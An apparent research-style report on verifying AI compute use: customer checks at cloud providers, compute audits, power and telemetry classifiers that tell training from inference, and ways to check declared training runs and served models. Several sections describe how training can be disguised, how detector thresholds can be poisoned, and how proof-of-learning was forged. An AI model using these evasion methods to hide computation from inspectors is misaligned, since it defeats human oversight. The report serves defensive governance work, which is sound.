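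Matching customers across two providers only works if both hold the same identifier for the customer. Two shell companies with the same owner have different tax numbers, so the providers would also have to compare beneficial owners, and a front man hired to pose as the owner would defeat that comparison. A match doesn't prove evasion, because many companies use two clouds in case one fails.

Alternatively, each provider could report its large customers to a regulator, which would add up the compute by owner. This is simpler than a scrambled comparison between providers, and it keeps competitors from learning about each other's customers. But it gives the government a list of everyone who does large-scale AI work, which many companies would dislike more than the scrambled comparison.

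### Privacy, competition and cost

Customers may object that these checks collect sensitive personal details and encourage the government to ask for more. Egan and Heim reply that a provider already holds the billing data and never needs to open the customer's code or files. That reply works well for the compute count but is less convincing for the owners' home addresses and identity numbers, which would be valuable to hackers. A provider could reduce the risk by storing those records apart from its ordinary systems and reporting only the high-risk cases, as Egan and Heim propose.

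Competition causes two problems. First, US antitrust law may restrict what competing providers tell each other. US authorities have said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for compute. Second, a provider may build models that compete with its customers' models. If Google asks a developer why it needs 50,000 chips, the answer could help Google's own researchers. The provider should restrict the answer to its compliance staff, or let the customer send it directly to the regulator.

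Strict US checks could also drive customers to foreign providers. The November rule limits this because it applies to US-controlled chips in data centres worldwide. But it can't stop customers from moving to providers that use Chinese chips, and those providers become more attractive as the rule becomes more burdensome.

Such checks can be expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies in the US spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expected a compute scheme to cost far less because it would cover only a handful of customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars. As an illustration, a thorough check costing $100,000 would add 0.2% to the cost of a $50 million training run.

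That reply applies less well to the rule the US actually adopted. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year, so the trigger affects much smaller customers. An operator also has to check who owns its customers to tell which are restricted companies, and it may have to ask about those customers' own customers. Small data centres with few compliance staff will find this much harder than Microsoft or Google.

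### Auditing what a provider supplied

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks and compute counts both depend on the provider's honesty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten methods that could be ready within about a year for verifying compliance with export controls. Four of them concern customers and what they do with the chips.

| Method | What it involves | Their rating |
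|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC checks | Searching corporate records for hidden owners before a sale | Medium effectiveness |
| KYC compliance audits | An independent auditor confirms that the exporter did its checks properly | Medium effectiveness |
| Line-of-business cross-checks | Comparing the declared use with what the company normally does | Low effectiveness |
| Compute provisioning audits | Auditing how much computing capacity a cloud provider gave its customers | Medium effectiveness, but new and fairly intrusive |

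The cross-check is cheap and could catch careless front companies, such as a furniture company that rents 1,000 GPUs. When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, it was mainly a tool for chip exporters. They expected it to become relevant to cloud providers if BIS began to regulate cloud access, which BIS has since done.

Compute provisioning audits are the most useful of the four for checking a provider's compute count. An auditor would presumably compare the provider's chips with its contracts, bills and usage logs. Suppose a provider has 10,000 GPUs, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its bills account for 5 million hours, and maintenance and idle time account for another 0.7 million. The remaining 1.5 million hours equal about 2,080 GPUs running all month, so the auditor would ask who used them. If the GPUs were H100s and a single Chinese company had used all those hours, its use would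 be almost three times the trigger.

Like the audits of security controls, this audit needs a complete inventory, checked against the chip maker's delivery records. A provider can also list chips it no longer has, so auditors would have to inspect some machines as well. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and used non-working replicas to fool inspectors.

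There is also nobody to do this work at the scale required. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald don't expect the $450 million requested for 2027 to be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. If the provider chose and paid its auditor, the auditor would have the same conflict of interest as in a SOC 2 audit.

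### When the provider is the suspect

In 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit. This was a relatively easy case because the customer itself was under suspicion and Microsoft could check the allegation against its own business records. KYC checks alone would probably not have revealed the problem, since Microsoft knew who the customer was and the problem was how the unit used the service. Suspension also has limited effect if the customer can move its work to another provider that doesn't know about the dispute.

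Megaspeed is a harder case, because the cloud company itself was under suspicion. It is based in Singapore and grew out of a Chinese gaming business. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of NVIDIA chips, and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get round export controls. NVIDIA said it had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips. In November 2026 The Vanguard USA, again citing TechCrunch, said the US government had reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a special entity list.

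None of this proves that Megaspeed broke the law. The suspicion covers two possibilities that need different evidence. If the chips went to China, an inspection or a location check on each chip could reveal it. If they stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies rented them, those checks would find every chip in the right place, so an investigator would need to know who the customers were. BIS and the lawyers disagree about whether such rentals were illegal at the time.

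The new rule would make Megaspeed's suppliers ask for its KYC records before they sold it more chips. But a provider that wanted to hide a customer would submit a false list, and a supplier eager to make the sale might not check it closely. Governments therefore need figures that don't come from the provider's customer database. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The imports would show roughly how many chips a company had received, and the power use would indicate how hard they were running, but neither would identify who had rented them.

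## Telling training from inference without reading customer data

Billing records don't show whether a customer's chips were training a model or serving one. Enforcing a rule about large training runs requires knowing which, because a company can legitimately use 10,000 GPUs to answer questions from the public. Workload classification is meant to tell the two apart using readings such as power draw and memory use, without opening the customer's files. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered this likely to be feasible but listed robustness to evasion as an open problem. Four studies from 2026 have tested how well classification works, including when people try to evade it.

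### The marks that training leaves

Training needs extra energy for the backward pass. A customer can spread that energy use over a longer period but can't update the weights without it. Energy use alone doesn't distinguish training from inference, though, because a busy inference service can use as much as a training run.

After the backward pass, the training software updates the weights. This step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and needs little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw drops briefly. Inference has no such step. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the weight update was the clearest sign of training on a single GPU.

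In a large training cluster, all the GPUs compute for a while, then exchange results and wait for the slowest, so their power use rises and falls together about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published figures in which computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Requests to an inference service arrive at random times, so its power use usually varies without a regular cycle.

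Some inference still resembles training. Reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while generating the answer depends more on memory speed. Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic an H100 did per byte of data it moved in 286 non-training set-ups. In 101 of them, the result fell within the range for training. A classifier therefore needs to use the pattern over time rather than a single snapshot.

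### From labelled runs to an alarm

Rahman and Tajdari's work shows how somebody would build such a system.

1. **Choose the signals.** They used nine readings that NVIDIA's management software reports once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data entering and leaving. Collecting these doesn't measurably slow the workload. An earlier system used more detailed counters, and its jobs took at least 13 times as long.
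2. **Collect labelled runs.** They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, on nine GPU models. About 30% of the runs were training in disguise.
3. **Fit a classifier.** They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and described each with 166 numbers, such as average power and how regularly it repeats. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, then learned which combinations separate training from everything else.
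4. **Set a threshold.** The classifier gives each window a probability of being training. A regulator looking for hidden runs might set a low threshold and accept more false alarms than a provider that doesn't want to bother its customers.
5. **Investigate alarms.** The provider can compare an alarm with the customer's stated purpose and chip-hours, ask for an explanation, or have somebody repeat the declared computation.

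The classifier labeled about 98.2% of the windows correctly on runs held out from the fitting, and five-second windows worked almost as well. Its accuracy on a GPU model left out of the fitting entirely stayed above 99% for ordinary, undisguised work. A regulator could therefore probably use one classifier at many sites, at least for recent NVIDIA chips.

### Measuring from outside the chip

An auditor can also measure a GPU's electricity use directly. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and took 930 five-second recordings of it running 17 openly available models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class.

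The study recorded inference only while models were processing prompts. This probably made the test harder, because prompt processing is the part of inference that most resembles training. But chatbots spend much of their time generating text, which the study did not record.

Kimpson and colleagues considered moving the meter out to the building's power supply, where one instrument could cover a whole cluster. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they used a simulated facility. The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or the network becomes congested, which makes the run harder to detect by searching for one fixed frequency. In the simulation, moderate drift reduced the detection rate of such a search from 98% to 23%. Their method instead tracks the frequency as it changes, using a technique borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It detected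 at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The larger uncertainty is whether real data centres behave like the simulated one. The training half of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against real power data.

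### How much hiding costs

All these detection rates fall when somebody disguises training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds, inventing disguises and then refitting the classifier. New disguises often worked at first, and one escaped detection completely. Once the classifier had been fitted on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A provider therefore needs to keep refitting its classifier as new disguises appear.

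In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier, and detection fell as low as 6% before refitting. After refitting on other disguises from that round, the classifier detected 43–87% of the ones it had not seen. Detection averaged 92.2% across all 20 families of unfamiliar disguises, so evasion is hard, but a provider has good reason to keep its classifier secret.

| Study | Detection of the hardest unfamiliar disguise | Cost to the evader |
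|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 43% | No figure |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra check for the power dip | Training 34–69% slower |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of day-long runs | 93% more computation |

In the first two studies, the hardest case was a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small number of weights. This matters more for a rule about modifying frontier models than for one about training them from scratch. The extra check for the power dip looks like a good remedy, but Gargiulo and Kulp set its sensitivity so that none of their ordinary inference recordings would trigger it. Its false-alarm rate needs to be tested on other people's inference before anyone relies on it.

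Disguising a training job could slow it enough to deter evaders. A 30-day job would take between 45 and 98 days at the speeds Gargiulo and Kulp measured for the hardest disguise. The 93% figure from Kimpson and colleagues fell only to 81% when they tuned the training settings to suit the evader. However, they used a model with 30 million weights, and the result may be different for a frontier model.

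Disguising a workload can also increase power use outside the GPU. In tests on a desktop computer, the rest of the machine drew 180–230 watts during several of Rahman and Tajdari's disguised runs, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's own readings did not show this increase, but a meter at the wall socket did. Using both would make evasion harder.

### Why most alarms could be false

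Even at 98.2% accuracy, most alarms will be wrong if training is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are training, and classifies one window from each. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flags 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flags 3.06% of the others, so it would raise about 99 correct alarms and 303 false ones. About a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

The general formula is:

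Share of alarms that are correct = (detection rate × share training) ÷ (detection rate × share training + false-positive rate × share not training)

| Share of jobs that are training | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of alarms were correct, because more than half of the runs were training. A cloud that rents GPUs to AI developers might have a similar mix. A site that has promised to do only inference might have almost no training, so an alarm there would be much weaker evidence of training, even though a regulator would care most about alarms at such a site.

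The provider learns more from the absence of an alarm than from an alarm. Of the roughly 9,600 jobs that raise no alarm, only about one would be training. This assumes that no customer disguises a training job. If all 100 training jobs used a disguise that the classifier detects 43% of the time, it would miss 57 of them.

A provider can avoid most false alarms by checking each job's size first. If only 50 of the 10,000 jobs use enough chips to fall under a reporting rule, and all 50 are inference, the classifier would raise one or two false alarms instead of 303.

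### Watching for longer

The provider could also wait for several alarms in a row. If errors in different windows were independent, three consecutive windows of an ordinary job would all trigger false alarms only about once in 35,000 times (0.0306³), while the classifier would still flag about 97% of training jobs three times in a row. But some ordinary jobs may look like training all the time, and the classifier would keep flagging them however long the provider watched.

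| Rule for the same 10,000 jobs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| Three in a row, errors independent | 97 | 0.3 | 99.7% |
| Three in a row, half the errors from jobs that always look like training | 97 | 151 | 39% |
| Three in a row, all the errors from such jobs | 97 | 303 | 24% |

There is good evidence that errors depend on the job. Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026) tried one of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of GPU. The version fitted to disguised training flagged every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five loads that cycled like training but trained nothing, including a regular stream of inference requests. Each of the three classifiers they tried labelled at least 97% of these recordings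 as training.

Missed detections can persist in the same way. Kimpson and colleagues simulated days of disguised training, each divided into 288 five-minute windows. They scored each window by the fraction *p* of training-free windows that looked at least as suspicious, and multiplied a running total by 1/(2√*p*). A typical window, with *p* = 0.5, multiplies the total by about 0.7, while a window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by five. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, so five such windows in a row are enough.

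This method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run. Against the strongest disguise, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. On average, 27% of the windows were detectable, so the method would have caught practically every run within a day if the windows had been independent. But some runs were detectable in only 1–7% of their windows. Most of the runs it had not caught after a day would have escaped this test however long it continued.

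### Checking against declared work

An inspector can avoid some of these problems by asking whether a chip is doing what its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. Kimpson tested this with 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The detector was built using only recordings of the declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and idling, so it needed no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unlike any of the declared activities.

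The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. These results are impressive but weaker than they appear. In 47 of the episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began. Nearly all of the 8.8 hours was idle time. Less than half an hour was text generation, which produced no false alarms, but in so short a time the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. The tests also left out the light fine-tuning that caused the most trouble in the other studies.

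The method depends on the reference recordings, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own machine. Kimpson used some of them to fit the detector and others to set its threshold. If the inspectors don't record any idling, the detector stays in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which makes it useless but also makes the problem obvious.

Corrupting the recordings used to set the detector's threshold can make it miss hidden training without any visible sign of a fault. The threshold is set so that only 5% of the windows in those recordings exceed it. If about 5% of the windows contain training, the threshold rises high enough to let hidden training pass. In one test, 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds in a recording of about half an hour, reduced detection of the best-hidden run to zero. The detector raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the inspectors would have had no reason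 to suspect a problem. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When idling was in the threshold recordings but missing from those used to fit the detector, the detector missed all 188 episodes.

Inspectors therefore need to control the machine during the recordings and spread them over several days. In a rough check, a detector using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. Inspectors should also test the detector on known training. Plain training is too easy a test, because the detector with the corrupted threshold still caught more than 99% of it while missing the hidden run.

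An alarm from this detector means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI computing set it off almost continuously, and so did training runs that discarded all their updates. The detector would suit an agreement under which an operator declares everything it runs and accepts an inspection when something doesn't match, but it would work poorly in an ordinary cloud, where customers change their software all the time without telling the provider.

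### Hiding from a provider and hiding from an inspector

An honest provider controls the meters and can compare an alarm with the customer's bills and network traffic. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore apply most directly to a tenant that hides training from such a provider.

An operator could hide training from an inspector who relies on readings from the operator's chips by inventing the readings or replaying old ones from a genuine inference job. No classifier can correct for that. The inspector needs readings the operator can't alter, from either tamper-resistant counters in the chip or sensors outside it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a third possibility, measuring how a GPU's timing and memory behave without trusting its firmware or counters. The paper treats these measurements as a complement to other safeguards because they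 give only statistical signs that a GPU is busy.

Outside sensors also have practical problems. Covering 10,000 GPUs individually would take 10,000 probes, all of which the inspector would have to protect. None of these studies tested one probe on several GPUs. A single meter for the building is much easier to guard, but the operator controls everything behind it. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the power swings characteristic of training, and an operator might install them for a legitimate reason, since those swings also cause trouble for the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves.

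Power is also a poor measure of how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives a limit that, leaving aside power for overheads such as cooling, comes down to this:

Hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (highest − lowest plausible energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and each could plausibly use between 1 and 1.4 joules. The inspector has to accept any total up to 140 joules. If the declared work actually used 100 joules, the other 40 could power 50 units of hidden work at 0.8 joules each. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

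With energy figures measured on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the hidden work could in the worst case equal 116% of the machine's maximum capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. If the inspector can repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the worst case falls to 5.9%. Without those powers, a power meter is much better for detecting the rhythm of training than for enforcing a limit on its size.

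### Monitoring a confidential machine

NVIDIA's confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters. This doesn't necessarily rule out Rahman and Tajdari's method, because its nine readings come from different software. But those readings pass through the GPU's driver, which on a confidential machine runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so the provider would have to accept figures from software that a dishonest customer controls.

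| Signal | What the provider can get in full confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Detailed performance counters | Nothing, because the mode switches them off |
| The nine management readings | Uncertain; the full set probably has to come from the customer's side |
| Readings through the server's management channel | Limited data about the card's health |
| Current in the GPU's power cable | Still measurable |
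| Power of the server or building | Still measurable |
| Network traffic | Amount and timing, but not content if the customer encrypts it |

None of the four studies describes a test in confidential mode. The delays that the mode adds could change the power pattern enough to make a classifier trained on machines running without it mislabel workloads. Testing this would require labelled runs recorded in confidential mode.

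Power readings can also reveal more than the customer agreed to. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models. A fast current probe might therefore undo some of the privacy the customer wanted from confidential mode. Slower sampling should reduce this risk with little loss of accuracy. When Gargiulo and Kulp used only one in 256 samples, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. A meter that reads the whole building's power a few times a second would probably reveal far less.

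### Clusters of real size and reinforcement learning

The largest machines in these experiments had eight GPUs, and the largest model trained on them had 70 billion weights. Frontier training runs are much larger, which may make detection easier because so many chips have to stay synchronised. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, even when the disguise was unfamiliar. The rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for changed power draw by only about 0.4% on a single A100, but by around 30% in their model of a synchronised cluster.

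Methods that need less synchronisation, such as DiLoCo, may weaken this advantage. Kimpson and colleagues designed their test for synchronised training and don't claim it covers unsynchronised runs. All the hardware experiments used NVIDIA chips, so they provide no direct evidence about Google's TPUs.

Reinforcement learning is a more immediate gap, since none of the four studies lists it among its workloads. A language model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the work is therefore ordinary inference. Rahman and Tajdari probably ran the closest test, in which they mixed training with a large amount of inference. Their classifier detected this kind of training 87% of the time when the mixture was unfamiliar.

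Suppose each cycle consists of nine minutes of generating answers and one minute of updating weights. Only two of the 20 half-minute windows in a cycle would contain training. A rule that waits for three alarms in a row worked well against independent false alarms, but it would miss this run. The provider would have to look for short bursts of training that recur over hours.

A developer can also generate the answers on one group of GPUs and update the weights on another. A classifier that examines chips separately would correctly label the first group's work as inference, even though its answers are part of the training run. The provider could link the two groups by the transfer of new weights between them after each update. Regulators would still have to decide whether the chips that generate answers count towards a limit on training.

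## Checking a declared computation by repeating or proving it

A classifier can show that a chip is probably training a model, but not which model or on what data. To learn more, an outside verifier can require the developer to declare its work and then check the declaration. A developer might declare that a training run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a limit of 10^25, and that the training data contained no examples of working cyberattacks. Or it might declare that its servers answer the public with the same model that passed a safety test. The verifier has to check these claims without taking away the weights or the training data, because developers would not agree to that.

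### Saved weights and a training transcript

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to trace the weights on a developer's chips back to a declared training run.

1. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip briefly stops the work and saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. It also logs a hash of the copy.
2. For each run, the developer keeps a transcript: the training data in order, the settings, the random seed and full copies of the weights, called checkpoints, saved at intervals.
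3. Inspectors pick some of the developer's chips at random, look for tampering and read the logged hashes. The developer has to produce a transcript that explains each one.
4. The inspectors choose segments of the transcript, repeat the training from one checkpoint with the declared data, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint.
5. If the transcript passes, they use it to check the rule, for instance by adding up the computation or searching the data.

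To keep the model secret, the developer at first hands over only hashes. It later loads the real data and weights onto a "trusted cluster", chips that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The inspectors learn whether the checks passed but never see the raw files.

Shavit also suggested rules that make false transcripts harder to write. Every run must start from random weights generated from a short seed, so a developer can't pass off one long run as several short ones. The developer must also commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will save.

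Larger training runs take fewer inspections to catch. Shavit assumed that each chip saves its weights about once every ten days and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. At a company with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to check about 770 chips a year to catch runs of roughly 10^25 FLOP, but only 60 for runs of roughly 10^26. These figures apply to runs at least twice the size of the limit, because weights saved before a run crosses the limit don't show that it did. For ten million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year for runs of 10^25 FLOP. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

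Shavit presented this as a list of problems to solve, some of them hard. The firmware can't easily identify which part of the memory holds weights, or detect whether the chip is doing AI work at all. Until it can, the developer will have to exempt some of its chips, and the inspectors' conclusions won't cover those.

### What random checks can find

Suppose a transcript has a million segments and the inspectors repeat 300 of them, chosen at random. If a share *q* of the segments is false, the inspectors' chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *q*)^300.

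| False segments in a million | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 950,000 |

Random checks therefore work much better for rules about a run's total size than for rules about its contents. A developer has to falsify many segments to hide a tenth of its computation. But it may need only a few training examples to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), and those fit in one segment.

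Shorter segments take less computation to check but require more storage for checkpoints. If the original computation is divided into a million segments, repeating 300 of them takes 0.03% of the original computation, but at 2 terabytes per checkpoint, the checkpoints fill 2 exabytes, which is impractical. With 10,000 segments, the checkpoints fill 20 petabytes, and repeating 300 segments takes 3% of the original computation.

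The table's figures also hold only if repeating a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance, instead of 95%, of catching a declaration in which 1% of segments are false. Honest developers can also fail an audit check by accident. If this happens for one segment in 1,000, 26% of their 300-check audits will include at least one failure.

### Why proof-of-learning failed

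The idea of repeating segments comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that a company could prove it had trained a model rather than stolen it. The trainer saved checkpoints, and a verifier repeated the steps with the largest changes in the weights. Since two machines rarely produce identical weights, the verifier accepted any result close enough to the saved checkpoint. Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

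Later that year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, claimed that they could forge a proof with much less computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, couldn't get one of that paper's methods to work. Another worked only if the forger chose the interval between checkpoints. In one test with an interval of 100 training steps, the verifier accepted weights that were 10% off. A verifier could defeat this forgery by insisting on shorter intervals.

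This didn't make proof-of-learning secure, because Fang and colleagues then found forgeries that worked whatever settings the verifier chose and took a fraction of the computation earlier forgeries needed. They exploited two weaknesses. The tolerance for honest error left room for dishonest steps, and the rule for choosing which steps to repeat was so predictable that a forger could steer the verifier towards steps that would pass. The verifier can easily fix the second problem by choosing steps at random after the developer has handed over the transcript. The first is much harder to fix. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

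A regulator also faces a more determined forger than proof-of-learning was meant to stop. Proof-of-learning was designed to deter thieves from claiming somebody else's model, and they gain nothing if the forgery costs more than training. A developer hiding an illegal run might willingly pay twice the cost of training to forge a proof.

### Testing whether a model saw the declared data

Since repeating segments is expensive, inspectors would like a cheap test for every segment, so that they can save the repetition for suspicious ones. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found one. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. They measured this as follows:

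Memorisation of an example = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

The score is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example, and then fades. If a developer claims to have trained on certain documents between checkpoints 7 and 8, those documents' scores should jump at checkpoint 8. Choi and colleagues saw this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and in other models with up to a billion. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

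The second tool fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples by deriving both from a random seed, which the developer calculates from hashes of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset changes both, so a developer can't look for a convenient order or design examples to push the weights towards a chosen result.

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on four kinds of false transcript.

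| What the developer did | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joined the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump, and the model shows no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints to smooth over the jump | The invented checkpoints show no sign of the declared data |
| Left out data it claimed to have used | Too many examples have low memorisation scores, even with 5% of the data missing |
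| Added data it didn't declare | The weights change unusually much, and repeating the segment gives a different result |

The last case matters most for a rule about dangerous data, and the tests are weakest there. Inspectors can't test for memorisation of documents they don't have. The unusual change in the weights was detectable when the developer added 50% more data of the same kind to a segment, or 5% of a different kind. A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. A developer could also hide the change by removing some declared data to make room for the undeclared data, although the memorisation test might then reveal that declared data was missing. Choi and colleagues didn't claim to cover such combinations. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the robustness of these methods as unresolved, along with the reverse task of proving that a model was never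 trained on a particular dataset.

The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning either, because the developer can't fix the order of answers the model hasn't generated yet. This gap is larger now than it was in 2023. Inspectors might be able to treat each batch of answers as a new dataset, but they would also have to confirm that the declared model generated them.

### Getting the same result on two machines

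Much of this trouble would disappear if an honest repetition gave exactly the same weights, but it usually doesn't, because computers round. In a common 16-bit format, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 equals 1 if the machine works from left to right. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, it gets −65,503, which the format can't store, so it rounds to −65,504 and the total is 0.

GPUs add thousands of numbers at once, and different types of GPU add them in different orders, which can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which multiplying two four-number lists produces 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. Over a whole training run, such differences grow until two developers who honestly run the same training end up with different models. Researchers have tried three remedies.

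In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculated with more digits than it needed, rounded the results, and recorded which way it had rounded the close cases. An auditor repeating the training on a different GPU copied those rounding choices. The trainer and auditor got identical weights across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models with 23 million and 117 million weights.

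In this scheme the auditor repeats the entire run, which takes at least as much compute as the original, so the scheme is meant for settling disputes. If the final weights differ, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of the half that contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of a million steps, they find the disputed step in about 20 comparisons. A judge then repeats only that step to see who is lying.

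Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on computers whose owners don't trust each other, instead makes every machine add numbers in the same order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights that was trained this way on 400 billion tokens. Anybody can repeat a step of the run on an ordinary computer, including a Mac, and should get exactly the published result. The auditor therefore doesn't have to allow for small differences, which a forger could exploit.

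Gensyn estimates that training this way takes about five times as long as with ordinary software, but that comparison leaves out the hashes it calculated after every step. With hashing switched on, as it was for the real run, its 48 GPUs processed 169,400 tokens a second, compared with 1.136 million for ordinary software, or 6.7 times as many. The run took about 28 days and would have taken about four with ordinary software. Gensyn expects to remove most of the delay from hashing by doing it on the GPUs.

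Even with exact results, 300 random checks of the run's roughly 85,000 steps would find a single false step only 0.35% of the time. Gensyn therefore has many volunteers check different steps until they have covered the whole run, which is possible because it published all the data and checkpoints. A frontier developer won't publish these, so its inspectors would have to do all the checking themselves on a trusted cluster.

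Badash and colleagues imitate the GPU in a way that doesn't require changing the developer's software. They worked out how several NVIDIA chips add and round, then wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPUs' on all 100,000 random test multiplications. This method would put no burden on the developer, and the auditor would only need to know which GPU did the work. But it covers only matrix multiplication, and so far only on NVIDIA's chips. Badash and colleagues haven't yet reproduced a whole model, let alone a run spread over thousands of chips.

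### Checking a served model

A served model is easier to check than a training run because each answer is a separate, small computation. The operator logs each prompt, answer and random seed. The verifier picks some answers at random and recomputes them on a trusted copy of the model. Recomputing an answer takes less time than generating it did. The original model had to generate one token at a time, but the trusted copy is given the whole answer and can process all the tokens together, as it would a prompt.

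The operator must not be able to choose which answers it logs. Gloria Z describes a design in which all of a data centre's encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, where the auditor picks packets. The operator then has to show that each packet belongs to a computation it had already declared. Somebody repeats that computation inside a confidential virtual machine, so that the auditor doesn't see the conversation.

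Rounding is also a problem here, because a tiny difference can change which word the model outputs. Three papers from 2025 describe ways to tolerate such differences.

*TOPLOC*, by Ong and colleagues, has the operator store a fingerprint of the model's internal values as the model generates text. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the values would take. In their tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms, even when the verifier used a different type of GPU.

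*DiFR* (Karvonen et al.) describes a method that does not need a fingerprint. If the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, they should generate nearly the same tokens, so the output itself serves as evidence and the check adds no overhead for the operator. The method detected when an operator had quantized the weights to 4 bits to save money. Using up to 300 tokens of output, it correctly ranked a random pair of one honest and one dishonest sample more than 99.9% of the time. A second version, which does use a fingerprint, needed only two tokens.

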